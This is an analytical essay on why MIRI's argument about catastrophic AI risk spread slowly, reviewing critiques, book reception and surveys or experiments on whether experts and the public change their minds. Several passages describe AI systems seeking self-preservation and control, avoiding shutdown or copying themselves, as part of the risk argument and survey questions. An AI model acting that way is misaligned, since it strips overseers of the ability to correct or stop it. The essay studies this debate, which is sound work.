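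It is harder to say how much credit MIRI deserves, as Alexander admitted. He reasoned that hardly anyone held this strange idea in 2000, an organisation set out to spread it, and it spread, so the organisation was probably doing something right. But he conceded that, for all he knew, the same number of people would vote Democrat if the Democratic National Committee did not exist. The evidence is better in a few cases. Legg had a MIRI grant for some of his early work, Tallinn said the institute brought the problem to his attention, and Chalmers wrote his paper after an invitation to its conference. But Good, Moravec and Vinge were already in print, so some of the spread would have happened without MIRI.

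The arguments reached the general public later. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. MIRI reports that it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year the majority leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe.

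*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October, according to the book's page on Kris Yotam's wiki. In December, MIRI (2025) told its supporters that the *New Yorker* and Audible had named it among the best books of the year, and that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. In a newsletter the following March, MIRI (2026) thanked those supporters and said the book might never have made the bestseller list without their help. So its place on the list partly reflects a following that MIRI had spent twenty years building.

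In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Brad Sherman, a member of Congress, held the book up in the chamber in January 2026. But the biggest burst of attention came from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. He warned that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly toward self-improving superintelligence. According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), the company's alignment lead echoed the concern and admitted that it had no clear solution. AI Safety Newsletter (2026) ran the news under a headline about AI risk being propelled "into the Public Eye". MIRI wrote that autumn that the global conversation on AI "has begun" and listed the resignation, calls from chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and several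 incidents of AI systems going rogue.

MIRI took twenty-five years to get from its founding to a bestseller, which is not obviously slow for an idea this strange. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. Unlike Wegener, though, MIRI thought it had little time, and its page *About MIRI* states that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". The pace also varied widely by audience. The argument reached some programmers and donors within a few years, academic AI researchers much later, and politicians and the public mostly after ChatGPT.

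### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky's May 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* is the most useful evidence about what put off sympathetic outsiders. In his summary, the institute argued that an advanced AI may arrive within 20 to 100 years and will have a utility function, a score that it tries to make as high as possible. The institute concluded that somebody must first work out a theory of "Friendliness" that makes the score fit what people want. This argument had seemed to him to skip important steps since he first heard it.

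Karnofsky thought the biggest gap was the assumption that the machine would pursue a score at all. He returned to the distinction he had put to Tallinn, now calling a program that only reports its answer a "tool" and one that acts on it an "agent". Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so he wanted an argument that advanced AI would be different. People often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper for this argument. But Omohundro opens by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts on the world to achieve them, so he assumes what Karnofsky doubted.

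He also objected that the scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. If weaker AI changed the world first, he argued, writing a theory of Friendliness now would probably be useless, a bit like designing Facebook before the internet.

Karnofsky's third objection went in the opposite direction, because he was more pessimistic than the institute about the fourth step. Even if the institute built a machine, proved it Friendly and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it. He rejected the institute's remedy and said that its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk.

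Some of Karnofsky's complaints were about the organisation. Two former employees had stolen about $119,000 in 2009, when the budget was $541,000. He also thought the staff tended to blame rejection on other people's inferior rationality instead of improving their arguments. He believed that claims with such large implications, if argued well, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but when he watched them speak, both seemed to disagree with the institute. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies and said that better endorsements or achievements might also change his mind.

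Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over as executive director, conceded a lot. After reading a draft, he commented that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In July, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the institute's arguments were "often vague". He quoted a writer who had tried to summarise a debate of Yudkowsky's, filled the gaps with his best guesses, and "still ended up with very little". Muehlhauser also said that, as far as he knew, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning its official advisors when he took the job. Most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice.

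Muehlhauser had a good answer about tools. He argued that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Companies now compete to sell agents, and he deserves credit for predicting that. But a reader in 2011 would have struggled to find this argument in anything the institute had published.

### Why nobody had written it down

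Muehlhauser's explanation was mostly that clear writing takes a lot of time and work. He guessed that Bostrom, an unusually productive author, would need more than two years to write a book that covered only a small part of what the two institutes had worked out in conversation. He later put the figure at about two and a half years, plus hundreds of hours of other people's help, to explain perhaps 10 per cent of the basics. At that rate, explaining all the basics would take about 25 years.

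Muehlhauser offered this excuse to a critic who wanted to know why MIRI's staff so seldom answered him, and the critic called it generic. It also assumes that readers need the other 90 per cent. The response to *Superintelligence* suggests that most needed only the first 10 per cent, which MIRI might have written down years earlier.

Yudkowsky gave a second reason, which seems better to me. Every critic has a different idea of the obvious solution. Kurzweil thought people should merge with the machines, Schmidhuber favoured machines that value a certain kind of complexity, and Karnofsky wanted tools. An answer to all of them would be very long, and critics whose solutions it left out would think MIRI had ignored the main point.

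Even so, Muehlhauser's reply included a short version of the case: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what we like, we can do things now to improve the odds, and we should do them. This version doesn't require a sudden jump, so it answers much of Karnofsky's objection about specificity. It was one of the clearest statements of the case available in 2012, but it appeared several thousand words into a forum post about a charity evaluation. It came from an outline Muehlhauser had developed with Christiano, Shulman and Nick Beckstead for a paper, which he said they would love to write but hadn't had the resources for.

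### Blogs, private words and missing credentials

The debate that Alexander reported in 2014 began with a remark on Tumblr that MIRI was mainly "a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". The critic, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's existence. He said that his own most cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed work combined. He considered citations, rather than newspaper articles by famous people, the direct measure of whether researchers were paying attention.

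MIRI's defenders replied that no journal existed for research on what would happen in an intelligence explosion, and that MIRI was short of staff. It wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into papers, and Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing and had a mathematics professor tutoring him in it. Some supporters thought journals were a waste of effort anyway. I think the critic was right that few AI researchers were building on MIRI's work. But his measure counts a chapter in an obscure volume the same as Russell and Norvig's textbook, which cited Yudkowsky and presented the subject to a large share of the world's AI students.

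The blogs and the Harry Potter fan fiction novel did recruit people. Muehlhauser believed that they had raised more awareness than precise academic papers normally would, and he called the novel surprisingly good at getting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. He may be right about awareness in general, but senior academics were unlikely to look for a new research problem in fan fiction.

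MIRI's vocabulary confused even careful readers. Karnofsky, who had read most of the Sequences, thought a "Friendly AI" team was a group building one particular kind of machine from a theory that later events would probably make irrelevant. Muehlhauser replied that the term meant people skilled at seeing how a piece of mathematics would affect things humans value, whatever kind of AI was developed. He called the confusion common and understandable. A busy professor who had read less of MIRI's work was unlikely to understand the term. Researchers now say "alignment", which Soares was among the first to use for AI, in 2014, according to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026).

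Yudkowsky calls a related problem inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense. His remedy was to write the steps out in order, but readers drop out along the way. Suppose an argument relies on 20 earlier essays and a tenth of the remaining readers quit at each one. Only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, would reach the end. They would understand the argument very well, but they would also be the people who already liked the author's way of thinking.

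Busy experts were less willing to start reading work by people without credentials. In 2011 Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (GiveWell, 2011). The remark is high praise, but it also suggests that Looks expected his colleagues to resist. In an interview that year, published by GiveWell, Karnofsky asked the institute about outside support. Its staff mentioned, as a smaller sign of validation, that Google had hired a friend of the community.

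### An institute with other things to do

MIRI never spent very long explaining itself. After its change of aim in 2003, it built communities from about 2006, did mathematical research from 2013, began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new plan. Its own summaries of this history don't quite agree. MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that it had mostly been building a movement because it lacked the money and people for research.

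In 2013 MIRI deliberately gave up much of its outreach. It planned to put less effort into reaching the public that year and more into mathematics, and its plan for 2014 left most of the outreach to Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute, Russell and others. *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. MIRI's plan was working when Bostrom and Russell became the best-known voices on the subject, and its own version spread slowly partly because it had chosen to leave outreach to others.

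MIRI says it mostly addressed people who might do relevant technical work. This was reasonable if the problem needed a few dozen exceptional mathematicians more than public support. But its staff also seem to have assumed that ordinary people would not respond well, and in 2023 the reactions to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and a podcast interview pleasantly surprised them. They could have tested that assumption much earlier by writing one magazine article.

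In 2018 the institute also decided to keep its new research private by default, for fear of helping others build dangerous systems. The policy must have lost the institute some attention from researchers, and donors still complained about it in 2025. But it can't explain much of the slow spread, because it came 18 years after the founding and applied to technical results, not to the case for worrying about AI. The new research also largely failed, so there may have been little to publish.

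The dates also weaken the popular explanation that MIRI put people off by claiming near-certain doom. Shulman said in 2012 that most of the institute's staff gave much lower odds of doom than Yudkowsky did. The institute was already warning that a carelessly built superintelligence would be disastrous, but near-certain doom became its public message only around 2021, after most of the years when its arguments spread slowly.

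### Other people's versions

Versions by better-placed authors did well with researchers. The table compares them with MIRI's own.

| Version | Author's standing | Conclusion | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's essays and papers, to 2012 | Self-taught founder, small non-profit | Disaster unless somebody solves Friendliness | Loyal readers, few citations |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Oxford philosopher | Serious danger | Bestseller, respectful reviews |
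| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Co-author of the standard AI textbook | Serious danger, with a proposed solution | Praise from Bengio and Pearl |
| *TIME* article, 2023 | Yudkowsky, still without a degree | Near-certain extinction | Most visited page for a week |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain extinction | Bestseller, divided reviews |

Russell's book gives all five steps, and Pearl said it made him a convert, nearly two decades after MIRI began publishing. We can't tell from this why MIRI's own version spread slowly, because Russell differed from MIRI in almost every way that might matter. He was eminent, he wrote in ordinary language for a commercial publisher, he stopped short of near-certainty, and he offered engineers something to work on. He had also been talking to researchers at AI conferences for years, and by 2014 MIRI was hearing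 that some of them had begun to ask what their students could do about the problem. We don't know which of these advantages persuaded Pearl, or whether he had ever read anything by MIRI.

Russell was a better messenger, but that wasn't enough to make Bengio act on the argument. Bengio praised Russell's book in 2019 but changed his public position only in 2023, after ChatGPT.

*Superintelligence* is a somewhat cleaner comparison because its content was closer to MIRI's. If the content was nearly the same, its better reception must have come from the author's position, the clearer writing or the date. Deep learning had begun to produce striking results in 2012, so the date is a plausible explanation. The last two rows help narrow this down. Yudkowsky had no more credentials in 2025 than in 2005, and his conclusion had become more extreme, yet the book sold. Its obvious advantages over his earlier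 writing were that its readers had used ChatGPT and that it was a proper book. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares stressed that it had a professional publisher, unlike much of their other writing, and that it was concise, at about 60,000 words, and aimed at a broad audience.

MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* even got the endorsements that Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Besides Bernanke, it lists early endorsements from the security expert Bruce Schneier, the biologist George Church, a retired three-star general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. A general's endorsement helps get the book read in Washington, though it is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable.

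### Did critics reject the content?

Many people who understood MIRI's argument did not accept it, which suggests that its presentation wasn't the only reason it spread slowly. In an old LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that mainstream scientists had never heard of MIRI's claims, and another pointed out that experts the site had invited to discuss them weren't persuaded either.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who knew the ideas well, argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that the lack of a good counterargument matters less the further ahead a prediction reaches. He asked for any pre-1950 forecast about the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem quaint. He was content for a few people to devote their lives to the subject but saw little worth adding to what they already said. Better prose would not have answered his objection, which was to the content of the argument,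 or at least to its timing.

Reviewers of the 2025 book also engaged with its claims. The harshest review known to the Japanese critic yomoyomo (2026, *触媒としての人工知能*) is Adam Becker's in the *Atlantic*. Becker found the idea of superintelligence vague, objected to treating brains and AI as alike, and suggested that a machine that seeks unlimited power and resources is a Silicon Valley billionaire's desires projected onto software. Yomoyomo, who is sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, liked that last point best but still thought the book's reasoning could not be dismissed out of hand. I find the billionaire point weaker than it sounds, because instrumental convergence is a claim about what helps in achieving almost any goal. A charity also benefits from having money and not being shut down.

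In her review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier raised an objection that is harder to answer. The systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were hand-coded, while today's learn from an enormous amount of human writing, yet MIRI has reached the same conclusion about both. She thought that learning from human text might give a machine some human values, which would count against MIRI's argument. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how the machine works, and that training systems nobody fully understands makes the problem worse.

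Both are partly right. The second and third steps are general claims that don't depend on the technology. The strong conclusion does, because a machine's chance of ending up with tolerable goals must depend partly on how it gets them. Someone who was almost certain in 2008 and is equally certain now should explain why such a large change in the technology made no difference.

Other reviewers were kinder. Datta (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praised the book's clarity about how today's systems work. El Español's *'Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos'* (2026) found that it gave enough reasons and was not sensationalist, but read it more as a warning than a prediction. Williams (2026), though, in *Book review*, called the title hyperbolic and had not planned to read the book.

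### The turn to the public

MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its two main stated reasons were that it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, added a dissenting note to the announcement. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that technical, preferably empirical, arguments aimed at government science advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Her argument fits the history above, since MIRI's own version had persuaded AI researchers less than any other audience.

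MIRI's communications work started slowly. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, written at the end of 2024, a former English teacher named Mitch admits that his team's output had been disappointing in his first six months. MIRI's rules forbid euphemism, weak arguments, haggling over policy and writing for applause. They allow bluntness even when it makes MIRI look less respectable. Mitch says the whole team was struggling to apply these standards when writing for readers who won't work through dense passages, and worried that lively writing would look like a sales pitch.

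Readers of his post argued about the bluntness. One reader thought that overstating certainty was damaging the whole movement's credibility, and that it would be enough to say that experts disagree and that building superintelligence without knowing the danger is reckless. Someone who seemed to know the organisation well replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus.

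Certainty also has advantages. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls that when he was advising on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over more prestigious groups, and it answered "moral clarity". Most people in AI safety, himself included, were confused and looking for the least bad small improvement. It is much easier to build a public campaign around a plain demand to stop.

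But the message has become less consistent in the retelling. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that they do not mean its central claim as hyperbole. In an interview that Exame published in September 2026, Soares said people should read the title more like a warning that we'll die if our bus goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but common sense is to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. That is a good argument for stopping, and people who put the danger at 20 per cent could accept it, though few of them would accept the book's title as it stands.

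MIRI told donors in December 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, though members of Congress had said the book was valuable to their thinking. It planned to produce less new material in 2026 and spend more time helping others raise the alarm with their own audiences. It had noticed that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem from a source they already trust.

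## Do experts change their minds when they meet the argument?

Many AI researchers remain unpersuaded by the risk argument. They may never have met a good version of it, or they may have met one and found it weak. Yampolskiy favours the first explanation, and lists ignorance of the literature and exposure only to weaker versions of the case among the causes of scepticism. If he is right, a good presentation should shift the views of experts who are new to the argument, and the change should last. If the argument is weak, they should object and keep roughly the opinion they had.

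Levitt reportedly changed his beliefs within an hour, but that is a single case. Several researchers have measured what happens with larger groups.

### What experts have heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field ran the study.

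Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Forty-seven per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 23 per cent for scalable oversight (supervising systems as they become more capable than their supervisors) and 21 per cent for instrumental convergence. Only 8 per cent knew "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

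Field's abstract gives the 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates how many had. Those 21 per cent knew the term well, another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 per cent had either only heard of it or never heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term well. Similarly, 43 per cent were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", though most of them presumably use the method at work. It means fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data.

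Field also reports that 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This is weaker evidence of support for the risk argument than it seems, because 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The first statement also covers more than machines escaping control. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

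### Does learning the ideas cause the worry?

Respondents who knew the ideas tended to worry more. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that the risks are overstated, a fairly weak relationship that accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Some comparisons show a larger difference. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, against 41 per cent of the rest. But the first group had only about 26 people, so 15 per cent is roughly four of them.

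Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation can't establish this, because worry may lead people to the literature. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who thinks the fear is silly will probably read little about it.

The safety researchers could also produce much of the correlation by themselves. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, while the academics and industry researchers together averaged about 3.33, a gap of 1.76. Suppose, to invent two numbers, that the safety researchers scored 2 points higher on familiarity and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Suppose also that among everybody else, familiarity and worry had nothing to do with each other. The whole sample would still show a correlation of

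0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.76) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

where 0.09 is the safety researchers' share of the sample and 1.19 is the standard deviation of opinion. So most of the −0.23 might come from having invited a group whose job is to know these terms and worry about them.

Refusals may also distort the survey results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to answer a similar survey in 2023 because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who expect AI doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If people who know the argument well and dislike it tend to decline, the knowledgeable respondents will be more worried than knowledgeable researchers in general.

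Field's study also included a small experiment, which is more direct evidence on this question than the correlation. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage, by Russell, was about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The control passage was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

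Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Some raised substantive objections. One compared a passage's extrapolation from past trends to the reasoning in Kurzweil's books. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Still, this was a randomised test on AI experts, and it gives the unfamiliarity explanation no real support.

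### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the case in about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

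About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer twice. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

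| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers to the argument raised their estimates most, and people who already knew it hardly changed theirs. We would expect this pattern if people are unpersuaded because they haven't met the argument. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. But people who know little about a subject may be easy to push in any direction, and the same 15 newcomers might have lowered their estimates just as far after an hour with a skeptic such as Yann LeCun.

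The study had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the setting. Kestin and Soares, one of whom gave the talk, acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk on extinction may feel pressure to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average shift is too high. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when people who found it eye-opening might decide they had known little before.

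The downward shift among experts is even less certain, because it comes from two people who rated their own knowledge of the argument and may not be AI experts. The audience as a whole was also very different from the field. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers almost the same question, without the clause about unimpeded companies, and the median answer was 5 per cent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

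An audience that heard eminent speakers on both sides moved much less. In June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 per cent first voted for the proposition that AI research poses an existential threat and 33 per cent voted against. By the end, only 3 per cent had changed their opinions, in the sceptics' favour, according to Munk Debates (2023). These people had also chosen to attend.

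### Readers without expertise

Scott Alexander had run a larger experiment, with a control, in 2016. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four of the essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers' overall concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays did significantly better than the placebo but not significantly better than one another. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

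Only about 2 per cent of Alexander's readers had never heard of the debate. Concern rose by 0.8 points among the 38 per cent who were only a little familiar with it. This was more than the average rise, but Alexander did not consider the difference meaningful.

Alexander also asked about separate parts of the argument. The average rating for whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and for whether people will invent human-level AI before 2100 from 5.7 to 5.9. The essays emphasised different points, but he found little sign in the noisy data that each essay raised belief mainly in the points it argued for. He suggested that readers who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step. If so, they weren't following the argument very closely.

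A commenter pointed out that readers could tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and that some might have agreed out of politeness towards a blogger they liked. Alexander had surveyed only half the sample beforehand, so the others had no earlier answer to adjust, and both halves responded the same way. This removes one source of bias, but some readers may still have agreed out of politeness.

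Later tests on the general public are less encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade people with a short text. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 per cent. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the rest left it unchanged.

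One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising them. One reader's explanation was that the experts mentioned in it put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent, which may have reassured the many people who had started with higher estimates.

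In the first of the polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people moved down, seven moved up and 12 did not move. The sample was small, but adding a few objections reversed the effect. A persuasion experiment that presents only one side may therefore reveal little about what people would think after hearing a fair debate.

The recent test most like Alexander's experiment was part of a study on a different question. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and mostly found that it does not. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. They analysed the answers of the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test.

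After reading the articles, those readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their opinion of AI's effect had changed than if it had not, and 37 times more likely if their confidence in testing had changed. But the results were inconclusive on whether they had changed their views about people losing control of AI, which is the question closest to the risk argument. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

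### Interviews and long debates

Some experts have heard the argument at much greater length in conversation. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. Gates later said the invitations did not mention AI safety, which would have reduced the usual bias towards people who already care about it. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly people.

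*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76 per cent of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent of AI alignment. Gates argued to them that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Those who disagreed often said that testing would catch the problem, that nobody would give a machine such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. These are mostly objections to the fourth step, that nobody knows how to instil goals reliably.

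It is hard to tell how much thought went into the objections. Yampolskiy quotes Russell's description of technical audiences visibly thinking "But, but, but..." when they first encounter the subject. Objections that occur to people this quickly may be right, but they don't come from long study.

Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about something, and 24 said they had. Gates tended not to ask those who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, and if nobody else had, the share would be about a quarter. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are the most encouraging results for the view that experts simply need to hear the argument, but they are self-reports to a friendly interviewer, there was no control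 group, and a "lasting effect" need not mean greater worry.

The interviews also suggest that experts may be readiest to reconsider the first step of the argument, which concerns whether and when human-level AI will arrive. Thirty of the experts said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of the 30 also estimated when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so those experts had moved on this step, as Hinton and Bengio did in 2023.

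Much longer exchanges have produced less agreement. In 2022, 169 people spent four months forecasting risks to humanity in a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-range questions. They had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

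Perhaps the two sides had not really understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions that would settle their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not credit their changes to anything said during the project.

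Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of their disagreement. Both sides thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, much as Shermer does. They said they would take more notice if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

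The argument failed to persuade people with very good forecasting records. That counts against it, and one reader of the results took it as an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough, but several things weaken that inference. The organisers had chosen people who already disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters rather than experts in the field, and their records don't cover questions about the end of the century. Karger and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier tournament were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. If so, someone's refusal to change their mind is weak evidence about the quality of the argument they heard.

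The contrast between the Harvard talk and the eight-week debate is also smaller when measured in odds. The Harvard audience went from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, which multiplied its odds by about 1.3 (from 1.02 to 1.32). The sceptics went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, which multiplied theirs by 1.2. The comparison is rough because the Harvard figures are means and the sceptics' are medians. An argument that multiplied everyone's odds by 1.3 would noticeably raise the estimates of people who were undecided, but barely raise those of people who had started at one in a thousand. To reach 20 per cent, the sceptics would have had to multiply their original odds by about 250.

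The studies fit the view that one essay or talk moves uncommitted people a little, and that even weeks of debate leave committed people far apart. But they don't separate the effect of expertise from that of commitment, because none of them tested how a single talk affects sceptical AI experts, or how eight weeks of debate affect undecided newcomers.

### A study that could tell the difference

A better study would start with AI researchers who are new to the argument. The invitation should not mention AI risk, and the payment should be high enough to attract people with no interest in it. To find out who already knows the argument, the organisers should ask participants what a capable machine would do if somebody tried to switch it off before it had finished its task, and why. This would be a better test than asking whether they recognise the term "instrumental convergence", because many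 know the idea under another name. People who give the standard answer would go into a separate group.

The rest could be assigned at random to read one of four texts of equal length:

- the best case for the risk argument
- the same case, together with the strongest objections and replies to them
- the objections alone
- an article about some other aspect of AI

Experts on each side should write and approve their own material, and the order of the two sides should vary, since whoever speaks last may have an advantage. Everyone would rate each of the five steps and the overall danger, then rate them again after six months.

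If experts are unpersuaded because they haven't met the argument, those who read both sides should end up more worried than those who read the unrelated article, and the difference should last. If the argument is weak, reading both sides should make little difference or leave them less worried, even if the one-sided case persuades people. The ratings for each step of the argument would show whether people had changed their minds about goals and control or had just become more pessimistic overall.

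The study would need to be much larger than Field's. Suppose people's answers on a ten-point scale typically shift by 2 points in either direction for no particular reason, and we want to detect an effect as small as Alexander's half point. A standard rule of thumb gives 16 × (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 256 people per text, or 1,024 in all. At a 10 per cent response rate, that means more than 10,000 invitations, and more still once we set aside the people who already know the argument. That is a lot, but the 2023 survey that Dietterich declined went to about 20,000 researchers.

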